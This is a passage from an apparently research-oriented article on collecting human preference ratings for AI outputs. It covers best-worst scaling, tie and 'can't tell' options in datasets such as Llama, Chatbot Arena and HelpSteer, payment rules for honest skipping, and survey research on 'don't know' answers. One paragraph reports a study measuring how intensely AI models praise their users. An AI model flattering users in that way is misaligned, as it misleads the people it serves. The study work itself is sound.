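The team then collected ten ratings of each of 100 reviews on several kinds of scale. A simple slider and a seven-point scale matched the reviewers' own star ratings equally well, with a correlation of 0.88. When the team used only one rating per review, sliders matched the best-worst ranking more closely than the other scales did. The simplest slider was also the quickest to use. The team concludes that researchers can rely on direct ratings for large collections.

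That conclusion is reasonable for product reviews, most of which are plainly positive or negative. It also fits the earlier results, where the rating scale did almost as well as best-worst scaling on single words but fell behind on difficult phrases. But when the team had raters use the slider on 8,000 replies in conversations, most of them written by AI models of the time, the correlation between raters was only about 0.3. The team didn't try best-worst scaling on these replies, so their results don't show whether it would have helped.

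### Best-worst scaling of AI outputs

The method works best on AI outputs when they are short and the property is easy to name. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how strongly AI models praise their users. They collected 718 judgements of which sentence in a set of four contained the most intense praise and which the least. "That's correct" is faint praise, for example, and "That's a brilliant and sophisticated observation" is strong. They calculated the usual score for each sentence and rescaled the scores to run from 1 to 7.

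Two of the researchers labelled the sentences independently, and their intensity scores agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises small disagreements less than large ones. GPT-5.4 rated the sentences directly on the scale and reached 0.62 against the human scores.

The sentences came from conversations on many subjects, but the researchers could mix them because intensity of praise means the same thing in all of them. The resulting scale is still relative. A 7 marks the strongest praise in this collection, and would mark weaker praise in a collection of milder sentences. The researchers then add up the praise in each response, which requires a true zero. Best-worst scores don't have one, so the researchers had to choose a zero when they rescaled the scores.

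AI models can also pick the best and worst items themselves, sometimes about as well as people. In *You are an expert annotator* (Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 judged the emotion in tweets that people had already scored by best-worst scaling. Its best-worst scores had an average correlation of 0.78 with the human ones, compared with 0.62 on the best scale when it rated tweets one at a time and 0.66 when it rated four at a time. But this test favoured best-worst scaling, because the human scores had been produced that way. On news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100, the advantage almost disappeared. When the prompts resembled the original human task, direct rating did better, by 0.73 to 0.69.

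In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025) gave models descriptions of wildlife that Bavarian foresters had written in 1845, and asked which animal was most common and which was least common. Counting both picks, the average kappa between two people was 0.43. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people just as well, GPT-4 reached 0.41, and the much smaller Ministral-8B reached 0.32. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with each other more than people did, with a kappa of 0.56. The task may be easier for these two models, or they may make similar mistakes.

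Some developers have trained models on the best and worst outputs without asking raters to pick them. In *West-of-N* (2024), Pace, Mallinson and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt, had a preference model pick the best and the worst, and added that pair to a reward model's training data. Because the two answers are far apart in quality, the preference model is less likely to have ranked them in the wrong order. The method improved reward models about as much as adding a similar quantity of human judgements. It leaves out the other 62 answers, including the close comparisons on which raters are most often unsure.

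### Four answers to one prompt

Raters can sensibly compare four chatbot answers to the same question, but not a poem with tax advice. Each set must therefore keep to one prompt, so the standard method cannot connect sets for different prompts and, as with pairwise comparisons, scores for different prompts are not comparable. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) apply this limit to AI-written memes in *From Perception to Punchline*. They argue that people can judge which of several captions for the same image is funniest, but cannot reliably compare jokes built on different images, so they train their reward model only on comparisons within a group of captions for the same image.

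The usual design also needs more answers than most prompts have. If each answer must appear in eight sets of four, and no two answers may appear together more than once, the prompt needs at least 25 answers. With only four answers, only one set is possible, and a single rater's scores will be 1, 0, 0 and −1 however good or bad the answers are.

To rank AI models, a developer can score the models instead of the individual answers. Each set then contains four models' answers to one prompt, and the combination of models varies between prompts. The developer counts how often raters picked each model's answers as best or worst across all the sets. This works because every model answers many prompts, even though each answer appears only a few times.

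The rater also has to read several answers before she can judge any of them. If she picks the best and worst of four 300-word answers, she reads 1,200 words and settles five of the six pairs. Comparing those five pairs separately would mean reading 3,000 words, so the method looks efficient if she can keep all four answers in mind. With long answers, she may forget the first by the time she reaches the fourth. Smaller sets should help, and picking the best and worst of three answers still ranks them all.

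Another option is to ask only for the best item. *UXR Point of View on Product Feature Prioritization* (2025) recommends this for survey respondents who use screen readers, because a grid of best and worst buttons takes them longer and can tire them. However, picking only the best of four items settles three pairs, instead of the five settled by picking both the best and the worst.

The middle items are less of a problem when they appear in many sets, because B may be best in one and C worst in another. With only one set per prompt, the developer has to ask a further question or leave the middle items unordered. Han and colleagues tried an interface on which raters dragged all four reviews along a vertical bar to show both their order and the distances between them, but it produced noisier results than two columns of buttons. Han and colleagues also describe a simpler addition by Tang and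 colleagues, who asked raters of summaries to grade the distance between the best and the worst on a three-point scale. This distinguishes a set of answers of similar quality from one with an outstanding answer and a terrible one, but it doesn't order the middle items.

### Is any of the four good enough?

Both models, like Bradley-Terry, use only the differences between values, so the best of four bad answers still scores well. If a chatbot gives four dangerous answers to a medical question, one of them will get a score of 1.

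An *acceptability anchor* is an extra question that ties the relative scores to an absolute standard. Marley and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Coast and colleagues in which 60 people read descriptions of 16 possible dermatology appointments, which varied in features such as the waiting time and the doctor's expertise. For each appointment, they marked the best and worst feature and then said whether they would attend. The first two answers compare the features with each other, and the third shows whether the appointment as a whole is acceptable.

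For AI outputs, the developer could also ask, "Are any of these answers acceptable?" If the rater says no, all four fall below her standard. If she says yes, at least the best one passes, and the developer could then ask "Are all of them acceptable?" to learn whether the worst one does too. A "both bad" button gives similar information in pairwise comparisons.

The anchor is easy to add to the model as a threshold t, the value at which an answer has an even chance of being acceptable. The probability that a rater accepts an answer with value u is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − t))). Suppose the answers again have the values 2, 1, 0 and −1. If t is −2, even the worst answer has a 73% chance of acceptance, but if t is 3, the best answer has only a 27% chance. The best-worst picks would look the same in both cases.

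An anchor can also make values comparable across prompts. If the developer sets t to zero for every prompt, a positive value always means "more likely acceptable than not". However, this requires raters to apply the same standard to a sonnet as to tax advice. The anchor also brings back differences in strictness between raters, which comparisons were meant to avoid. The developer can estimate a separate t for each rater, but needs enough judgements from each to tell a strict rater from one who happened to see bad answers.

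### What disagreement shows, and what the picks hide

In best-worst scaling, some disagreement between raters is necessary for accurate scores, although in most annotation projects it is a warning sign. Suppose A and B are almost equally good and both clearly better than C and D. If half the raters pick A as best and half pick B, each scores 0.5, which correctly puts them level. For this reason, Mohammad (2017) argues in *Word Affect Intensities* that researchers should judge best-worst data by split-half reliability, which tests whether the final scores are repeatable, and not by how often raters agree.

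Under the maxdiff model, two raters who assign exactly the same values to four items (2, 1, 0 and −1) will give the same pair of picks only about 27% of the time, so raters can share a ranking perfectly and still have low agreement on individual sets. Quality checks also need to allow for disagreement. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez mixed in questions with known answers and excluded raters who got more than 30% of them wrong, but they accepted either answer when two tweets were equally good candidates.

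This use of disagreement depends on undecided raters splitting evenly. Mohammad told raters to select any one of the words if several expressed equal anger. If raters shared a habit, such as picking the first word on the list, it would look like a real preference, as it would in pairwise forced choice.

Scores near zero can also mislead. An answer that raters never pick as best or worst scores 0, and so does one that half of them pick as best and half as worst, such as a sarcastic joke that some people love and others find offensive. A developer would need to handle the dull answer and the divisive one differently. Keeping the best and worst counts separate distinguishes them without collecting more ratings.

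Best and worst picks, like a forced choice between two outputs, reveal little about any one rater's uncertainty. The models that de Palma and Kilani study even assume that no one ever finds two options equally desirable. If a rater considers four answers equal, her forced choice of best and worst still records five preferences that she doesn't hold.

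## Which opt-outs raters are offered and what happens to them

Raters can report that two outputs are equal only if the developer gives them that option. Even then, developers often delete opt-outs or convert them into something else before training.

### "Tie" and "can't tell" in the first experiments

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to click "tie" if two clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. The researchers stored each tie as half a win for each clip, which pulled the two clips' scores closer together, and left every "can't tell" out of the data.

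The instructions also influenced how often contractors needed these buttons. For a hopping robot, contractors were to choose the clip in which it moved further to the right or, if the distances were about the same, the one in which it was higher. For a balancing pendulum, the researchers told contractors to expect many ties, because the pendulum had often fallen, and many "can't tells", because it was often off the screen. But if one clip showed the pendulum still up and the other didn't show it at all, contractors were to choose the first. Rules like these lead raters to state a preference where they might otherwise opt out, so an opt-out rate depends partly on how the developer defined "better".

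The team did not report how often contractors opted out. Its simulated raters always preferred the clip with the higher score. In games where points are rare, both clips often tied at zero, although ties never made up a large majority of the data. The researchers thought that ties were still informative as long as they were not too common.

### Low grades in place of opt-outs

For *Llama 2*, Meta's raters had to pick the better of two outputs, but could then grade the difference as "negligibly better / unsure", the lowest grade. This grade doesn't distinguish a rater who thinks the outputs are nearly equal from one who is unsure and may suspect a large difference, for example because one output contains a claim she can't check. In both cases, Meta stored the rater's choice, and training still pushed the winner's score above the loser's. *Llama 2* gives the share of pairs with this grade only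 in a chart.

In its safety data, Meta had raters pick a winner from each pair and separately recorded whether each output was safe. Neither output was safe in 35% of pairs, but the data still shows which one raters considered less bad. A "both bad" button would have recorded only that both were unacceptable.

A year later, Meta removed the word "unsure". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists four grades: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". For both reward modelling and DPO, the researchers kept only pairs with the top two grades and discarded the rest as too similar. An undecided rater who picks a winner and marks it "marginally better" has therefore opted out in effect, though she can't tell this from the label. The rule also discards "slightly better", which may be a real preference. Stiennon and colleagues had found low-confidence choices worth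 keeping, but a company that collects as many comparisons as Meta can more easily do without some of them. The section on preference data doesn't give the number of discarded pairs.

Llama 3's raters could also improve the preferred output, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. The researchers then ranked the edited version first, the preferred output second and the rejected output third. Unlike a "both bad" click, this gives the developer a better answer to train on when both outputs are poor.

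### What happens to a tie when raters disagree

Raters for MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, used a five-point scale with a tie at the midpoint. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with a relevant graduate degree judged each of the dataset's 10,461 pairs. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports that in a subset of 4,847 answers from 80 raters, 3,515 named an overall winner, which suggests that about 27% were ties.

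Many of these ties disappear when researchers combine the answers. MultiPref's official two-way labels come from a majority vote, so if two raters choose A, one chooses B and one chooses the tie, the label is A. Each group has only two raters, so there is often no majority within a group. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, so about half of the experts' labels must depend on some convention for settling disagreements.

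When two experts disagreed, one rule the researchers used to choose the label ranked A over B over tie. If one expert answered "B" and the other "tie", the label became B, and the label was a tie only if both experts chose it. The researchers also considered ranking A over tie over B. This lowered a correlation between leaderboards to 0.467, where 1 means identical order, while ranking B over tie over A did not disrupt the leaderboard. They traced the effect to an imbalance in the data, in which B won 1.78 times as often as A. For their main comparison, they used only pairs on which both raters in each group agreed, to avoid this problem.

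### Buttons for visitors who are unsure

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gives visitors two opt-outs, "tie" and "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that these buttons are for people who are unsure. But neither label means "unsure". A visitor who can't tell which of two answers to a legal question is correct must call them equal, call them both bad, guess, or leave without voting. It is therefore hard to tell from the records what these votes meant.

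Visitors can also keep chatting until one model does better. Few seem to do so, since conversations averaged only 1.3 turns. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, which gives curious visitors a reason to vote even without an opinion. Chiang and colleagues describe their ranking method mainly for wins and losses, and note that it would also work with ties.

More recent projects still label these buttons differently. The annotator guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) list "Tie" and "Both Fail" separately. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a "Tie" button for equally good responses and a "Both bad / cannot judge" button for wrong answers, malformed answers and items that nobody could judge reliably. Raters in that study could see the correct answer, so they would often have known that both responses were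 wrong, but a click on the second button doesn't show whether they knew this or were unable to judge.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let raters answer "about the same" and add a note to explain any choice, but excluded these ties when testing the reward models. The repeat session included only pairs that had first received a preference, so it doesn't show whether raters who answer "about the same" would do so again.

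### Why NVIDIA withheld the tie

*HelpSteer2-Preference* describes a rating scale with no tie option, which NVIDIA left out to keep raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. The only opt-out was "Neither response is valid", for outputs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

The data partly support leaving out a tie button. When two outputs had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences might have gone unrecorded if raters had been offered a tie button, although some may reflect a shared habit, such as favouring longer outputs.

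Even without a tie button, 22% of pairs ended in a tie because raters disagreed and their average grade rounded to 0. The team excluded these pairs from training, although it had paid for at least three judgements on most of them. Agreement between the raw grades was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.489, compared with 0.878 after filtering.

Under 10% of pairs had fewer than three usable judgements, either because raters skipped the pair or because they chose "Neither response is valid". This figure combines the two opt-outs and counts pairs instead of answers, so it doesn't show how often raters used either one.

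For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues removed a pair if even one rater chose "Neither response is valid". If each rater chose it 5% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would remove 14% of pairs with three raters and 23% of pairs with five. Raters tend to recognise the same terrible outputs, so the real loss at that rate would probably be smaller. The rule also tends to remove the prompts on which the models did worst.

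The table summarises these choices. Dashes stand for missing figures.

| Dataset | Opt-out or nearest equivalent | Share of answers | Treatment of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari clips, 2017 | "Tie"; "can't tell" | — | Tie: even split; "can't tell": left out |
| Llama 2, 2023 | "Negligibly better / unsure", after naming a winner | Growth shown in a chart | Winner kept, with no extra margin |
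| Llama 3, 2024 | None; lowest grade is "marginally better" | — | Lowest two grades discarded |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | "Tie"; "both are bad" | — | Kept as votes |
| MultiPref, 2024 | Tie at the midpoint | About 27% in one subset | Majority vote sets the official label |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | "Neither response is valid"; skip | — (under 10% of pairs fell short of three judgements) | Answer excluded |
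| HelpSteer3, 2025 | "Neither response is valid"; task flags | — | One "neither" removes the pair; flagged tasks get no rating |
| Chatbot memory, 2026 | "About the same" | — | Not used to test reward models |

The gaps in the third column make formats hard to compare. A high opt-out rate could mean that the outputs were similar, the raters lacked expertise or the button was convenient, but no one can investigate which if the rate isn't published. The problem is probably worse for commercial models. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, even developers of open models have not released their complete human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

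### Effort, pay and reasons

How often people opt out also depends on how much work it saves. In Christiano and colleagues' study, contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, up for "tie" and down for "can't tell". A typical comparison took three to five seconds, so opting out saved almost no time. In the Atari tasks, the researchers asked contractors to minimise "can't tell" responses unless they were truly confused.

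HelpSteer3's raters could save much more work by skipping a task. To judge a pair, they scored each output on five qualities, wrote 50 to 250 words about how helpful each output was, and wrote 10 to 50 words justifying their preference, at least 110 words in total. If they flagged the task as unsuitable, they didn't have to rate it.

The flags did at least record a reason. The guidelines list eleven, including personal information, requests for medical or legal advice, and tasks beyond the models' abilities. Raters outside the coding group could flag a task that required coding skills, so the developer could send it to a programmer. The option "Neither response is valid" is about the outputs, and raters had to justify it in writing like any other preference. Asking for a reason makes an opt-out more informative, but some raters will guess if guessing is quicker than writing one.

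Pay can push raters toward skipping or toward guessing. Suppose judging a pair takes four minutes and skipping takes 20 seconds. If both pay a dollar, a rater earns $15 an hour by judging and $180 an hour by skipping. If skips pay nothing, a rater who is still undecided after four minutes earns the dollar only by guessing. Paying by the hour avoids both problems but also removes the reward for working quickly.

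### A payment rule for honest skipping

*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes a payment rule that gives people an incentive to skip a question exactly when their confidence is below a threshold T, which the developer sets. The rule applies to questions with one correct answer, such as whether a photo shows the Golden Gate Bridge. The developer mixes in some check questions whose answers it already knows, without telling the rater which they are.

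Pay starts at a small amount. Each correct answer to a check question multiplies it by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. In Shah and Zhou's example, where T is 1/2 and there are three check questions, pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents.

To see why this works, let R be the rater's pay before a check question and p the probability that her best answer is correct. If she skips, she keeps R. If she answers, she gets R/T with probability p and nothing otherwise, so her expected pay is pR/T. This is more than R only when p is greater than T. Because R cancels out, the decision doesn't depend on how much she has already earned or how she handles the other questions. She doesn't know which questions are checks, so she should follow the same rule on every question.

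With two possible answers, the likelier one always has at least an even chance of being right. A threshold of 1/2 would therefore never make anyone skip, and the developer needs a higher one. Let T be 3/4, with three check questions and a maximum of 80 cents. The starting amount is 80 × (3/4)³, or about 34 cents. A rater who is 90%, 80% and 60% confident in her three answers can expect:

| Questions she answers | Expected pay |
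|---|---|
| None | 33.8 cents |
| The first | 40.5 cents |
| The first two | 43.2 cents |
| All three | 34.6 cents |

She does best by answering the two questions on which her confidence exceeds 75% and skipping the third.

A gentler rule would also encourage raters to skip honestly. The developer could split the 80 cents equally among the three questions and pay the full share for a correct answer, three quarters of it for a skip and nothing for a mistake. But a rater who guessed on every question would earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under the multiplying rule. A rater who got one question wrong and skipped the other two would also earn 40 cents.

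Shah and Zhou wanted to rule out the second case. They required that a rater whose attempted answers to the check questions are all wrong gets only the minimum pay, and proved that the multiplying rule is then the only one that encourages honest skipping. At a confidence of exactly T, the rater must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

T × (pay if correct) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if she skips

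Suppose the minimum is zero, and she gets one question wrong and skips the rest. Her pay must be zero. For any question she skipped, the right side of the equation is then zero, and since pay can't be negative, both amounts on the left must also be zero. So she still gets nothing if she answers that question, even correctly. Repeating the argument shows that one mistake always reduces her pay to zero. Since "pay if wrong" is zero, the equation also shows that a correct answer must multiply pay by 1/T.

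Shah and Zhou tested their schemes on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with more than 900 pairings of workers and tasks. The schemes often improved data quality twofold or more, at the same or lower total cost. The basic rule assumes people maximise their expected pay, but because one wrong answer forfeits the whole payment, a cautious rater may skip even when her confidence is somewhat above T.

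### Why the rule does not work for preferences

The rule needs an answer key, which most preference questions don't have. If a rater likes the friendlier of two poems, the developer can't mark her wrong. The rule also doesn't reward a correct tie, so a rater who is certain that two outputs are equally good gets the same pay as one who skips because she has no idea.

Using the majority's choice as the key would pay the rater for predicting other raters' choices. Suppose T is 3/4 and she strongly prefers A, but believes that 60% of other raters prefer B. If only one other rater judges the check, neither answer gives her a 75% chance of matching that rater, so she should skip despite her preference. On another pair she has no preference, but expects 80% of raters to choose the longer output, so she should choose it too. The rule would suppress honest minority views and reward guesses that reinforce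 the bias towards length.

A developer could still use the rule on pairs where one output contains a known factual error. This would reward raters for checking facts carefully, but not for saying honestly whether they prefer one of two accurate answers.

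## What survey research found about offering "don't know"

Opinion polls, like preference questions, have no answer key, and pollsters have argued for decades about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Without it, people who have no opinion may pick a side anyway. But people who could work out what they think may choose "don't know" because it is quicker.

### Opinions that people do not hold

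The classic evidence for manufactured opinions comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

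Answers from 1956 predicted answers from 1960 as well as answers from 1958 did. If people changing their minds explained the result, the 1956 answers should have predicted less well, because there had been more time for change. Converse could find only one plausible model that fitted this pattern, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random each time. An answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question is a *non-attitude*.

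This "black and white" model lets researchers estimate how many people are guessing. If a share s of people have a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2, because half the guessers repeat their answer by luck. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so 70% of people would be guessing. Asking a third time doesn't identify all the guessers, since a quarter of them take the same side all three times. Of every 100 people, 47 or 48 would do so, and 17 or 18 of those would be guessers.

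The 70% is only a rough illustration, because the model fitted just one question almost perfectly. That question was about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, and Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

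Several critics blamed the questions instead. They argued that someone with a stable opinion may still give varying answers to a poor question, according to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute. Converse had partly anticipated this objection. He found that answers to the same questions were much more stable among people who had shown concern about the topic without prompting elsewhere in the interview. The questions evidently worked for people who cared, although such people may also be better at making sense of a vague question. Smith thought it was a mistake to divide people sharply into believers and guessers, and that people range from firm opinions through weak or confused ones to none at all.

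Smith also reports evidence that doesn't depend on repeated interviews. In a 1978 experiment, interviewers asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question didn't mention "don't know", 4.7% gave that answer, compared with 22.4% when it did. In a Gallup poll, 96% of people had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but 25% didn't know whether the budget was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was. The poll is weaker evidence than the experiment, since a person can sensibly want a balanced budget without knowing whether the current one is balanced.

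### Saving effort

The psychologist Jon Krosnick provided a theory for the case against offering "don't know" in 1991. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) summarises the underlying model, in which a careful respondent understands the question, searches her memory, forms a judgement and matches it to one of the available answers. *Satisficing* means taking shortcuts through these steps, for example by choosing the first answer that seems acceptable. "Don't know" is an especially good shortcut because it avoids nearly all the work.

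People may choose "don't know" because they have no opinion or because they want to avoid the effort of forming one. Both theories predict that people will choose it most often when the question is hard or when they find such questions difficult. If people with little education often say "don't know" about tax policy, for example, either theory could explain it.

In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) used nine experiments from three household surveys to test how offering a "no opinion" option affected the remaining answers. The least educated respondents chose the option most often, and it was also more popular late in the survey and among people who put in little effort. If it had been filtering out guesses, the people who still took a side should have given better answers, for example by repeating them more consistently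 at a later interview. But the answers were no worse when the option was left out. The team concluded that offering it may lose meaningful opinions without improving the data. Many survey organisations now leave it out.

However, these surveys took place around 1990, in person or by telephone, so respondents could tell the interviewer they didn't know even if the question didn't offer that answer. In one large collection of mainly telephone polls, the median share who did so was about 4%. Online respondents have no interviewer to tell, and Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* reports that people are much less likely to skip questions online than when speaking to an interviewer. An online poll without a "don't know" option is therefore closer to forced choice, and closer to what people rating AI outputs see on screen.

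### An online experiment with 4,810 people

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested both theories in late 2022. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 4,810 Americans from the online panel Prolific, matched to the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and showed a random half a "don't know" option below the two other answers. Both groups knew that they could skip questions. People who took a side then said how sure they were, and at the end everyone answered five factual questions about politics.

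The group that wasn't offered "don't know" skipped 10 questions out of 19,240. The other group skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. Being allowed to skip was therefore almost useless as a substitute for a visible "don't know" option. That 15% rate varied by topic, from about 6% on the minimum wage to 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax (levied on inheritances). Later in the survey, Elkjær and Wlezien repeated three questions with the formats swapped between the groups. One person wrote to complain that they had no idea whether to keep the estate tax, had said so the first time, and now had to invent an answer.

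When people could say "don't know", average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8% of all respondents. On three questions, including the one on the estate tax, the majority disappeared. But among those who took a side, the balance between support and opposition hardly changed. On average, it moved 1 percentage point further from an even split, which could easily be chance. The largest shift was 3 points, on vaccine mandates (p = 0.04). Chance alone would produce a shift that large about 4% of the time, so with eight questions, the probability of at least one such result is roughly one in four.

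The effect was much larger among the 18% of people who got no more than one factual question right:

| Policy | Shift away from an even split, low-knowledge group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10.0 points | 0.019 |
| Abortion (*Roe v. Wade*) | 7.2 points | 0.012 |
| Infrastructure bill | 5.6 points | 0.023 |
| Transgender military service | 5.0 points | 0.096 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 points | 0.21 |
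| Border security, capital gains tax, vaccine mandates | No shift in this direction | — |

On the estate tax, people in this group split almost evenly when they had to take a side. When they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who still took a side wanted to keep the tax. On the first five policies in the table, offering "don't know" made almost no difference to the results for the best-informed 36%. The option could therefore change comparisons between the two groups, and on abortion and infrastructure it changed which group appeared more supportive.

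Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that offering "don't know" matters mainly for poorly informed people and for issues the public pays little attention to. The estate tax is one such issue, but abortion isn't. Perhaps some people had a firm view on abortion but did not recognise the name of the court ruling in the question.

People who were offered "don't know" were also more confident in the answers they gave, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as a sign that the option removes non-attitudes, since satisficing theory gives no reason to expect higher confidence. However, people with slight but real preferences may also choose "don't know", which would raise the average confidence of the remaining answers too.

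Their most useful estimate is that when "don't know" was not offered, 37% of the people who would have chosen it answered at random and the rest had a preference. The share who answered at random was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. So both theories are right about some people, and the proportions depend on how much people know. The estimate assumes that people who would have said "don't know" to save effort have the same preferences, on average, as those who take a side when the option is offered.

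A little algebra shows why so much guessing had so little effect on the overall result. Let d be the share of people who would choose "don't know", g the share of those who guess when they can't, and m the support among people who take a side even with the option available. Guessing then moves the result towards an even split by

d × g × (m − 0.5)

With d = 0.15, g = 0.37 and m = 0.68, about the average here, the shift is 1 percentage point. If opinion is evenly divided, m is 0.5 and the shift is zero however many people guess. A stable result therefore doesn't prove that the answers are sincere.

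The formula also assumes that guesses split evenly. Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, found signs that they lean to one side. They asked 663 adults in North Carolina about trade agreements such as NAFTA, and 51% first answered "neutral". Among the rest, slightly more people opposed the agreements than supported them. When the researchers pressed the neutral group to pick a side, enough chose support to create an overall majority in favour. Among people who often thought about trade, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one. The study shows how pressing people for an answer can reverse a poll's result, although Cobb and Nance did not randomise the formats and some neutral people may have had a real leaning.

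### Why a midpoint is not a "don't know"

A midpoint differs from a "don't know" much as a tie differs from "can't tell". A neutral person is halfway between the two sides, while someone who doesn't know has no place on the scale. The two answers therefore affect an average differently. Suppose two raters grade output A as +2 against output B, on a scale from −2 to +2. If a third rater answers 0, the average falls to 1.33. If she answers "don't know", the average remains 2 but rests on two judgements instead of three.

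People don't always distinguish between having a neutral opinion and having no opinion, particularly when the form offers a midpoint but no "don't know" option. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, asked people who had chosen the midpoint what they meant by it. Most had no opinion, and had apparently chosen "neither" because it was less embarrassing than saying so.

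Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, tested the effects of offering a midpoint and a "don't know" option in a survey of students at an Austrian university. The 1,282 students who finished it rated their satisfaction with the student union on 20 items. Each student was randomly assigned one of four scales: four ordinary answers alone, those four plus a midpoint, those four plus "don't know", or those four plus both.

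| Format | Midpoints chosen, out of 20 | "Don't knows" chosen, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| With midpoint only | 7.1 | — |
| With "don't know" only | — | 6.4 |
| With both | 4.0 | 6.1 |

Adding "don't know" nearly halved use of the midpoint, so many students had evidently been choosing the midpoint because they didn't know. Few had evidently been choosing "don't know" because they were neutral, since adding a midpoint barely reduced its use. Midpoint answers fell more sharply among students who hadn't voted in union elections and so probably knew less about the union. Unlike the Prolific panel, these students also left many items blank, and offering "don't know" reduced the blanks by 6 to 10 percentage points.

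Only 7% of the invited students finished the survey, and the midpoint had either a face symbol or no label, so its meaning was unusually open to interpretation. Despite these limits, the results suggest that uncertain raters will choose "tie" when there is no "can't tell" button, as on Chatbot Arena. A developer who reads every tie as "equally good" will then overestimate how often two models perform equally well.

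### From opinion polls to AI outputs

A page for judging AI outputs resembles a web survey, with a question and a fixed set of answers, and its layout affects the models trained on the results. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe an experiment by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, in which people labelled tweets as hate speech or offensive language. People applied each label more often when the two questions were on separate screens than when they shared one, and models trained on the separate-screen labels performed better.

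People who rate AI outputs have the material in front of them, unlike many poll respondents. Someone who has never heard of the estate tax has nothing to base an answer on, but a rater can read two explanations of why the sky is blue before saying which is clearer. Nobody has an opinion about two new texts before seeing them, so forming a judgement on the spot does not make it a non-attitude. Raters should guess out of ignorance less often about tone or clarity than poll respondents do about tax.

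Guessing remains a problem when the right choice depends on facts that are not on the screen. Suppose that one output gives a safe dose of a drug and the other a dangerous one. Pharmacists prefer the safe answer 90% of the time, while other raters can't tell and choose at random. If half the raters are pharmacists, the safe answer wins 70% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry margin that fits this rate is 0.85, compared with 2.2 for the pharmacists alone, so guessing has removed more than half of the difference that the model was supposed to learn in training. The survey results suggest that a "can't tell" button would prevent many of these guesses, provided that raters recognise when they don't know enough to judge.

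Raters may also judge hundreds of similar pairs, and payment per pair can reward skipping. That makes the satisficing argument stronger than in a ten-minute poll, particularly since Krosnick and colleagues found that "don't know" options attracted more people late in a survey. *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation by Beck (2025), cites an analysis of a crowdworkers' forum in which pay was by far the most important motive. In Beck's own experiments, people also did less as the work continued or became harder. They became slightly less likely to label tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on, and were less likely to correct a suggested answer if they had to supply the right value themselves.

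Forced choice doesn't stop raters from saving effort, however, and careless clicks are harder to spot than "can't tells", which the developer can count.

In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested a "don't know" option directly by having people label tweets for hate speech. According to the position paper by Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, half the labellers had the option, fewer than 3% chose it, and the distribution of labels did not change. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter treat this as preliminary evidence that the option does not encourage satisficing.

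The result is reassuring but provides little evidence about long shifts. In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a slide presentation of the experiment, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) describe a task of only 20 tweets. It is also unsurprising that the labels didn't change, because so few people used the option that it couldn't move the distribution by more than about 3 points, whatever those people would otherwise have answered. Labelling one tweet is also a different task from choosing between two long answers. In the 2025 dissertation, Beck cites only this experiment on the value of a "don't know" label, which Beck considers still unclear.

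A "don't know" can be useful even if it doesn't improve the remaining labels. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a 2022 study by Bassignana and Plank, in which people marked relations between names in texts of several genres and could flag a label as uncertain. A model trained on the data performed worse in the genres where people used the flag more. Because the flag accompanied a label instead of replacing it, the researchers learned where people were unsure without losing their answers.

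## Why people decline to choose

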